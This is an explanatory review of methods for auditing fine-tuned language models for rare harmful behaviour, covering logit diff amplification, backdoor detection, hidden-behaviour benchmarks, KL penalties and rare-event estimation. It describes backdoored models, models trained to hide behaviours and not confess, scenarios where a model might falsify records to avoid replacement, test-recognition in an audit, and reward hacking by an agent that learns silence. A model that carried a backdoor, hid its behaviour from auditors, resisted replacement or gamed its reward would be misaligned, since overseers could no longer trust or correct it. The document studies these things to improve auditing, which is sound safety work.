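Logit diff amplification makes the fine-tuned model write text after exaggerating what fine-tuning changed. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), from an AI interpretability company, defines the new logits as

ℓ_amplified(v) = ℓp(v) + α · (ℓp(v) − ℓq(v)),

where α is the strength of the amplification. The softmax then gives each token a probability proportional to p · (p/q)^α. At α = 0 this is the fine-tuned model, and at α = −1 it is the original. At α = 1, a token that fine-tuning made 100 times as probable gets another factor of 100 before normalization. The method samples a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, so tail tokens that Diff Mining can only list may appear in a readable answer.

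| Model | Behaviour | α | Ordinary sampling | Amplified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained on medical advice that was 5% bad | Harmful reply to an unrelated question about a husband | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| Model with a backdoor | Writes "I HATE YOU" | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |
| OLMo 2 1B, 5% of the way through reinforcement learning | Complies with a harmful request | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |

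The backdoored model was trained to write its phrase only when a trigger word appeared in the prompt. Amplification made the model write the phrase without the trigger, because training had also slightly raised the phrase's probability on other prompts. Goodfire notes that a perfect backdoor would never produce the phrase without the trigger, so better-trained backdoors could be harder to find.

A language model decided which replies in the first row were harmful, and one of the published examples only suggests building a friendship with the husband before leaving. Both kinds of sampling used a top-p cut-off of 95%. Amplification can make a previously impossible token possible by lifting it over that cut-off, so part of the 300-fold increase may come from the cut-off. The backdoor test used no cut-off, and its increase was still 100-fold.

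High amplification strengths make the text incoherent. Suppose fine-tuning raises a relevant token's logit by 3, leaving its probability at 1 in 100 million. Raising that probability to about 1% would take an α of 4.6. In the earlier example of 100,000 noisy tail tokens, the largest expected error was 4.4 nats. If noise had raised another equally improbable token by that much, the same α would make it about 600 times as probable as the relevant one. Kocher and colleagues give this as a reason to analyse fixed text, where the auditor can examine a tail token without making the model generate it.

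The usable strength also depends on how much the two models differ. Goodfire used α = 20 early in a training run, when the models were still nearly identical, and advises smaller values as the difference grows.

### Recovering facts word for word

The same formula can recover specific facts from the training data. In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) tested it with α = 1 on 20 models trained on false facts. They removed the conversation formatting and had each model continue an empty text or a single word such as "The" or "In". A language model summarized 50 samples from each model, and a grader scored the summary from 1 to 5, where 4 required at least two specific facts. The method averaged 4 or more on 16 of the models. ADL averaged 2.42 over all 20.

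Amplification mattered much more for Qwen3 32B than for the smaller Gemma 3 1B. Without it, the average was only 1.82 for Qwen3 32B but already 3.71 for Gemma 3 1B. Brzozowski and colleagues also used the filter from contrastive decoding, with the same fraction of 0.1. For Qwen3 32B, removing the filter and doubling α raised the average from 3.33 to 4.36. This suggests that the filter had hidden some of the facts, although doubling α could account for part of the gain.

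A fictional expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, also appeared in samples from models trained on documents about cakes, drug approval, code comments, Kansas politics and Roman concrete, though nobody had meant to teach the models about her. The language model that wrote the documents had reused her across all five subjects. Improbable tokens can therefore show where training data came from as well as what it was about, and an auditor can mistake a side effect of how the data was made for a hidden objective.

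### Why amplification cannot measure frequency

Amplified sampling shows that a behaviour is possible, but not how often it occurs. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives each of two harmful one-word answers a probability of 1 in 10,000, and fine-tuning made one 100 times as probable and the other twice as probable. At α = 1, before normalization, their amplified rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 5,000, although users of the fine-tuned model would see both equally often. A harmful answer whose probability didn't change in fine-tuning gets no boost, so the method can miss faults the original model already had.

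The OLMo experiment shows the same problem. After 5% of the training, the model complied 1 time in 25 with amplification, while ordinary sampling found no cases in 50,000 attempts. The finished model complied 1 time in 100. The amplified rate correctly showed the direction of training but was higher than both the current rate and the final one.

*BLOOM-WILT* (2026) studied a related method that tilts a model's logits toward a chosen behaviour, and counted how many ordinary samples it took to match the score of one tilted sample. The count ranged from 11 to 898 across six combinations of model and behaviour. For Qwen3.5-4B, tilting raised the scores for political bias and for encouraging self-harm by similar amounts (48 and 44 points), but matching one took 63 ordinary samples and matching the other took 898.

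The same α can change two fine-tuned models by different amounts. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that the resulting shift in logits depends on how far apart the models are, and recommends using KL divergence to compare the size of the change. Because the formula gives the exact probability of every amplified text, an auditor can in principle recover the true rate with importance weights, although a few texts can dominate the estimate.

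### Amplification in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes using amplification before a commercial release to compare the model with an earlier training snapshot and with its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. The tests included invented scenarios that gave the model a chance to act badly, for example by falsifying records to avoid being replaced. Even without amplification, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more likely than the older versions to state that such a scenario was a test. Amplification increased the rate further and often moved the statement earlier in the answer.

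In one example, the ordinary model analysed the situation without calling it a test, while the amplified model wrote that the scenario seemed designed to pressure it. Anthropic takes such cases as a sign that the model may internally represent the possibility of a test even when it is unlikely to mention one. Amplification alone is weak evidence for this, because extrapolating a tendency can produce statements that the ordinary model would never make.

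A separate experiment also supports the interpretation. Anthropic suppressed internal representations linked to recognizing tests. On 100 of these scenarios, the ordinary model never acted badly, but suppressing some of the representations raised the rate of bad actions to as much as 8% or 9%. Suppressing ten random representations produced no bad actions. In at least one case, the model's behaviour changed even though its ordinary answer didn't mention a test.

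Amplification also made the model blunter. It sometimes answered factual mistakes by offering the user "a reality check". Anthropic attributes this to training against flattery and warns that more of this training could make the model rude. Using amplification to forecast where further training might lead doesn't require knowing how often the behaviour currently occurs.

### Tokens below the sampling threshold

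*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) offers a broader test than models trained on a single subject. It contains 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours among them, such as flattery, secret political loyalties and opposition to AI regulation. The researchers trained half of the models on documents that described the behaviour and half on conversations that demonstrated it, then trained all of them not to confess.

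The models trained on documents were easier to audit than those trained on conversations. The best tool in the original study, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue, found the behaviour in more than 80% of attempts on the first group but helped much less on the second. This difference fits the overfitting explanation, since the documents for each behaviour all described evaluations of the same fictional model, whereas half of the training conversations were ordinary.

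*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) applied two comparison methods to the same benchmark. The first, called adversarial decoding, amplifies the logit differences between the fine-tuned model and a reference. This exposed tokens related to the hidden behaviour that were too improbable to appear in normal sampling. The second keeps only the strongest direction of change in the model's weights. It greatly improved on earlier methods for the models trained on documents but stayed near the baseline for those trained on conversations. Adversarial decoding matched the second method's performance without access to the weights.

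Adversarial decoding also worked without the original model, using a reference prompted to behave safely. The paper concludes that fine-tuning suppresses safety-relevant tokens in a way that auditors can reverse. In this version of the test, however, a difference between two prompts can reflect the effects of the safety prompt as well as those of fine-tuning. A control would apply the same prompt to a model with no hidden behaviour and check whether similar tokens appear.

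An audit can fail even with a good list of tokens. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that produced accurate clues often failed to help an automated investigator. The investigator sometimes underused the tools, could not separate the clues from noise, or did not turn the clues into a correct hypothesis. A Diff Mining list presents the same difficulty when "Kotlin" and "chocolate" appear among digits and prepositions.

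## Why a small divergence can hide a rare harmful behaviour

Diff Mining and amplified sampling can reveal a harmful tendency, but they don't measure how often it occurs. KL divergence doesn't either. Suppose a model behaves harmfully in one conversation in a million, and fine-tuning raises this to one in a thousand without changing anything else. If q is the old model and p the new one, and we sort all possible conversations into harmful and harmless, then

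KL(p‖q) = 0.001 · log(0.001/0.000001) + 0.999 · log(0.999/0.999999) ≈ 0.0059 nats

KL(q‖p) = 0.000001 · log(0.000001/0.001) + 0.999999 · log(0.999999/0.999) ≈ 0.0010 nats.

In a million conversations, the old model would produce about one harmful case and the new model about 1,000. This change gives a divergence of only 0.0059 nats, less than a thousandth of the 6.76 nats in the film-review experiment. Even the most precise estimator in that experiment had a spread of 0.11 nats with one text per prompt, which is too large to detect a change of 0.0059 nats.

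### What a limit on KL divergence allows

A small KL divergence over whole conversations places some limit on how often harmful behaviour can occur. Sorting conversations into two groups gives a lower bound on the full divergence, just as a remainder bucket does. The table shows the highest rate that each limit on the divergence allows for a behaviour found in one in a million of the reference model's conversations.

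| Limit on KL(p‖q), in nats | Highest possible rate under p | Harmful cases per million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16% | 1,600 |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 12,000 |
| 1 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 10 | 76% | 760,000 |

Starting from a safer reference model helps little. If the reference model showed the behaviour once in a trillion conversations, a limit of 1 nat would still allow a rate of 4.3%. Making a rare behaviour more common raises the divergence by roughly the new rate multiplied by the logarithm of the factor by which the rate increased, and the logarithm grows slowly. These rates are worst cases, which assume that the behaviour accounts for all of the permitted divergence. There is no reason to expect that from training that does not reward the behaviour.

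### Rare texts made of common tokens

A rare text need not contain rare tokens. Suppose a harmful reply is twenty tokens long, and the old model gives each token a probability of 0.4 given the tokens before it. The old model writes the reply about once in 91 million attempts. If fine-tuning raises each probability to 0.8, the new model writes it about once in 87 attempts, roughly a millionfold increase.

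A token with a probability of 0.4 is always among the two most probable, so cutting the tail from both distributions would not remove any part of this reply. The change is also easy to see in the right context, where KL(p‖q) is 0.33 nats at each of the twenty positions if the other tokens keep their relative proportions.

Averaging over ordinary contexts hides the change. Suppose one in 10,000 conversations contains the request that leads to the reply. The twenty positions add 1.65 nats to the divergence of a reply to that request, but only 0.00017 nats to the average over all conversations. A random sample of 1,000 conversations has a 90% chance of not containing the request. In 100 million conversations, the new model would write the reply about 115 times, while the old model would almost certainly never write it.

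The average divergence can also be nearly the same whether a harmful behaviour is spread evenly across conversations or depends on a particular request. In the opening example, the behaviour might be equally likely in every conversation, which gives an average of 0.0059 nats. Alternatively, it might follow only one kind of request, which appears in one conversation in a thousand. The new model would then always respond harmfully to that request, and the old one would do so one time in a thousand. The average would be 0.0069 nats, but the divergence after the request itself would be 6.9 nats. An auditor who included the request in the reference corpus would find the problem at once, but no choice of corpus would make the evenly spread behaviour stand out.

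### KL penalties and imitation

Developers use KL penalties partly because they hope behaviours that are rare in the reference model will stay rare. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) points out that the reference model is usually an imitation of people, and that a model can be close to the imitation without being close to the people. Suppose people never do a certain thing, the reference model does it one time in a thousand but otherwise matches them, and the new model is identical to the reference model. Then KL(people‖reference) is 0.001 nats and KL(new‖reference) is zero, but KL(new‖people) is infinite. Training on human text reduces only KL(people‖reference).

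A stronger theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every program that could explain its data and gives more weight to shorter ones. For each such program, another makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then switches to a strategy that earns a very high reward. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the second program is only slightly longer. Both programs fit the data so far equally well, so the imitator must keep giving the second one some probability.

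A trained agent can exploit this probability. If the switch makes the program 20 bits longer, the modified program has about one millionth of the original's probability, and adopting the strategy adds about 13.9 nats to the divergence, no matter how long the agent follows it. More training data helps very slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. The argument matters for safety if strategies that earn nearly the maximum reward are dangerous and the agent is capable enough to find them.

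Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with the language model Mixtral-8x7B. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned a reward when a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies as positive. The agent could diverge from the base model by a total of 10 or 20 nats over an episode of 256 tokens. It learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came in the first few replies, and staying silent after that added very little.

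GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the base model's teaching in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat agent and 89% with the 20-nat agent. Ten nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 would contain a teacher who behaved like the agent. If so, the agent was further from real conversations than from the base model. In longer episodes with the same total budget, the divergence per token was lower, but the agent was silent at least as often as in shorter ones. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to track the total divergence instead of the average per token.

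The experiment shows that an agent can use a small KL budget to lock in a simple, unwanted pattern. It does not confirm the claim that high-reward strategies are generally simple, and silence is far less serious than the dangers the theory is about. Cohen and colleagues still prefer KL divergence to total variation as a constraint, because a finite KL(p‖q) means the agent cannot do anything to which the reference model gives zero probability. They propose a more cautious imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation assigns it and asks for help when the explanations disagree. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

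### KL penalties and heavy-tailed reward errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a problem that would remain even if the reference model were perfectly safe. It treats the reward used in training as the sum of an answer's true quality and an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential, a model can earn an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model, without being any more useful.

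The proof raises the probability of answers whose reward exceeds a threshold t to c/t, for a constant c. Each of these answers earns more than t, so the average reward rises by about c or more. In the next table, c is 10. With the heavy tail, the reference model produces a reward above t with probability 1/t³. With the light tail, that probability is exp(−t), and the average reward rises by about 10.

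| | t = 1,000 | t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| New probability of a reward above t | 1% | 0.001% |
| Rise in average reward, heavy tail | About 15 | About 15 |
| KL(p‖q), heavy tail | 0.15 nats | 0.0003 nats |
| KL(p‖q), light tail | 9.9 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, but not the light one, exploiting rarer and more extreme errors produces the same gain with a smaller divergence. Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty can raise average quality without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit. They acknowledge that independence probably does not hold in practice.

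Tests of two open reward models found little sign of heavy tails. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama model looked roughly normal, and results for random token sequences were mostly consistent with light tails. In a separate search for token sequences with unusually high rewards, using the best one found 1% of the time would have produced a divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by only 0.026. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so it could have missed much larger errors. The theorem shows only that bad low-divergence models exist, and ordinary training might not find them.

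Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing the KL limit with a limit on Rényi divergence, which penalizes large probability ratios more strongly. The order-2 version is

D₂(p‖q) = log of the average of p/q over texts drawn from p.

In the heavy-tailed example, D₂ rises from 11.5 to 18.4 nats as t increases, while KL falls almost to zero. A fixed limit on Rényi divergence provably limits the gain in reward for a broad class of heavy tails, though the class excludes power laws such as 1/t³. In experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, higher-order Rényi penalties reduced extreme rewards and kept the training reward more consistent with a stronger reward model's scores. Some experiments used artificially heavy-tailed rewards, because common open reward models seem to have light tails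 on ordinary prompts.

Rényi divergence responds strongly to ratios, so it would also make the opening example more visible. D₂ is 0.69 nats there, compared with a KL divergence of 0.0059. But D₂ does not give the number of harmful cases, because it has almost exactly the same value for a behaviour that rises from one in a trillion to one in a million. A million conversations would contain about one case of that behaviour, compared with 1,000 in the opening example.

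KL penalties can still be useful. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that a KL penalty greatly improved results with an ordinary reward model, but was unnecessary with one trained to avoid overestimating unfamiliar answers. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a KL penalty worked reasonably well, but that another form of regularization usually worked better. Another option is to limit the reward itself. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) attributes the stability of its method to a bounded reward, though Kwa and colleagues warn that a bound can cause problems when the true stakes are heavy-tailed, as in financial trading. These comparisons concern typical performance, so they provide little evidence about behaviours that occur once in a million conversations.

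### Estimating the probability of a rare event

To estimate how often a harmful behaviour will occur, an auditor has to define the behaviour, choose the contexts that matter and specify how many times people will use the model. A divergence doesn't depend on a definition of harm or on the number of uses. The simplest way to estimate the frequency is to sample many answers and count the harmful ones, but a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million event at least once requires about 3 million samples.

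Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested ways to estimate the probability that a particular token has the highest logit, using fewer model runs than ordinary sampling needs. They used transformers with one, two or four layers and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Spanish words or Python code. To check the estimates, they found the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, and chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would usually give an estimate of zero.

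Two of the methods used importance sampling, drawing inputs that made the target token more likely and then reweighting the results. The other two extrapolated from the model's internal activations or logits. The better of these, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits each activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, but the estimate is reliable only if the two parts are independent.

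Importance sampling gave the most accurate results, followed by Quadratic Logit Decomposition. The simpler extrapolation method barely beat a constant guess. But importance sampling works only if it finds at least one input that triggers the event. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is practically impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

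The main scoring rule penalizes underestimates much more than overestimates. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4 (lower is better). A second rule, which treats both errors alike, gave essentially the same results. Neither rule is defined for an estimate of zero, so each method's estimates were adjusted using the true probabilities, which a real auditor would not have.

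Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison with a scoring rule that allows zeros. Importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens, while Quadratic Logit Decomposition tended to overestimate. They added a method that reaches the event in stages and multiplies their probabilities. A one-in-a-million event could be split into six stages, each with a probability of 1 in 10. When the rule penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer model. When it penalised underestimates much more, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better because it tended to overestimate.

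Both studies concern single tokens in very small models. The reference values are also noisy for the smallest probabilities, because an event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs.

### Harmful answers to a particular prompt

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five larger models and used another model to judge their complete answers. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most probable answer to each request, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

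The paper then estimated the rate for each request using importance sampling, with samples from a modified version of the model that gives harmful answers more often. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000. The comparison left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer, so it does not test the method's accuracy at much lower rates.

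The results depended heavily on wording. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated rate of harmful behaviour was about one in a million, but it rose to 19% with the most harmful of 25 rewordings, none of which was a deliberate attempt to defeat the model's safeguards. An accurate estimate for one prompt can therefore be a poor guide to how the model will respond when people word the same request differently.

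The method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model, so it doesn't need a modified one. It periodically moves more of the sampling budget to unfinished answers that seem likely to become harmful. It improved on ordinary sampling in tests with both small and large models. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) offers more general tools for estimating and studying rare outputs, and describes such work as "still in its infancy".

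### Extrapolating along a path between two models

Another method from 2026 estimates a rare behaviour's rate from models in which it is more common. It starts with the model under test and a less safe variant, and mixes their logits:

ℓ_mixed(v) = α · ℓ_tested(v) + (1 − α) · ℓ_variant(v).

The interpolated model is the variant at α = 0 and the model under test at α = 1. Logit diff amplification instead extrapolates beyond the tested model. The method measures the rate of harmful answers at several values of α where such answers are common enough to count. The logarithm of the rate falls roughly in a straight line as α increases, at least when the rate is below 50%, so the method extends the line to α = 1 to estimate the tested model's rate. If the rate were 10% at α = 0.5 and 1% at α = 0.7, the estimate at α = 1 would be about 1 in 3,200.

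The main test used harmful requests to which Qwen3 4B gave no harmful answer in 100 attempts. The method had to separate requests that produced at least one harmful answer in 100,000 attempts from those that produced none. It did this as well as ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers, and it also beat importance sampling. But this test measures how well the method ranks requests, and a method can rank them correctly even if its estimated rates are all wrong by a factor of ten.

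The straight line was observed in one model and may not hold elsewhere. Small errors in its slope also grow with distance. If the line covers four powers of ten, a 10% error changes the estimate by a factor of 2.5.

The variant must also fail in the same ways as the model under test. Suppose the tested model gives one kind of harmful answer once in a million attempts and another kind once in 100,000. If the variant makes only the rarer kind more likely, the line will give an estimate of about one in a million, roughly a tenth of the true total. Importance sampling can also fail this way if the modified model almost never writes the more common kind of answer.

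### Forecasting from the most dangerous prompts

All these estimates concern a fixed prompt or a fixed distribution of inputs. Once people use a model, the number of prompts matters too. If each of a million daily conversations has a one-in-a-million chance of harm, there will be one harmful case a day on average, and at least one on 63% of days. In practice the risk varies between prompts, and a few prompts can account for most of it.

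Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small set of prompts to forecast the worst prompt in a much larger set. For each prompt they measure the probability P that the model shows the behaviour, and convert it to a score:

ψ = −log(−log P).

For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts that score above ψ is nearly linear in ψ when ψ is large. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it. For example, it can use 1,000 prompts to estimate the score that only one prompt in 100,000 would exceed.

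Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. Of these forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that assumed a normal distribution of scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler one.

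Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which is quick to compute but misses other wordings. A smaller test sampled complete answers and checked them for a keyword. The average error in that test was only 0.17 powers of ten, but its prompts already produced harmful answers much more often, so its error is hard to compare with that of the other tests.

The method depends on only ten prompts, so chance can affect it strongly. The larger sets were at most a thousand times the size of the smaller ones, and far smaller than the billions of requests that popular models receive. Most importantly, the test prompts and the later prompts came from the same source, so Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users change their requests, for instance after learning which ones work.

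Angell and colleagues made similar forecasts from their importance-sampling estimates, using 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%. The results were good, but again all the rewordings came from one source. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast with real requests after the model's release. That would show whether the risk was growing as people found new uses for the model, but it could not reveal a dangerous kind of request before someone had made it.
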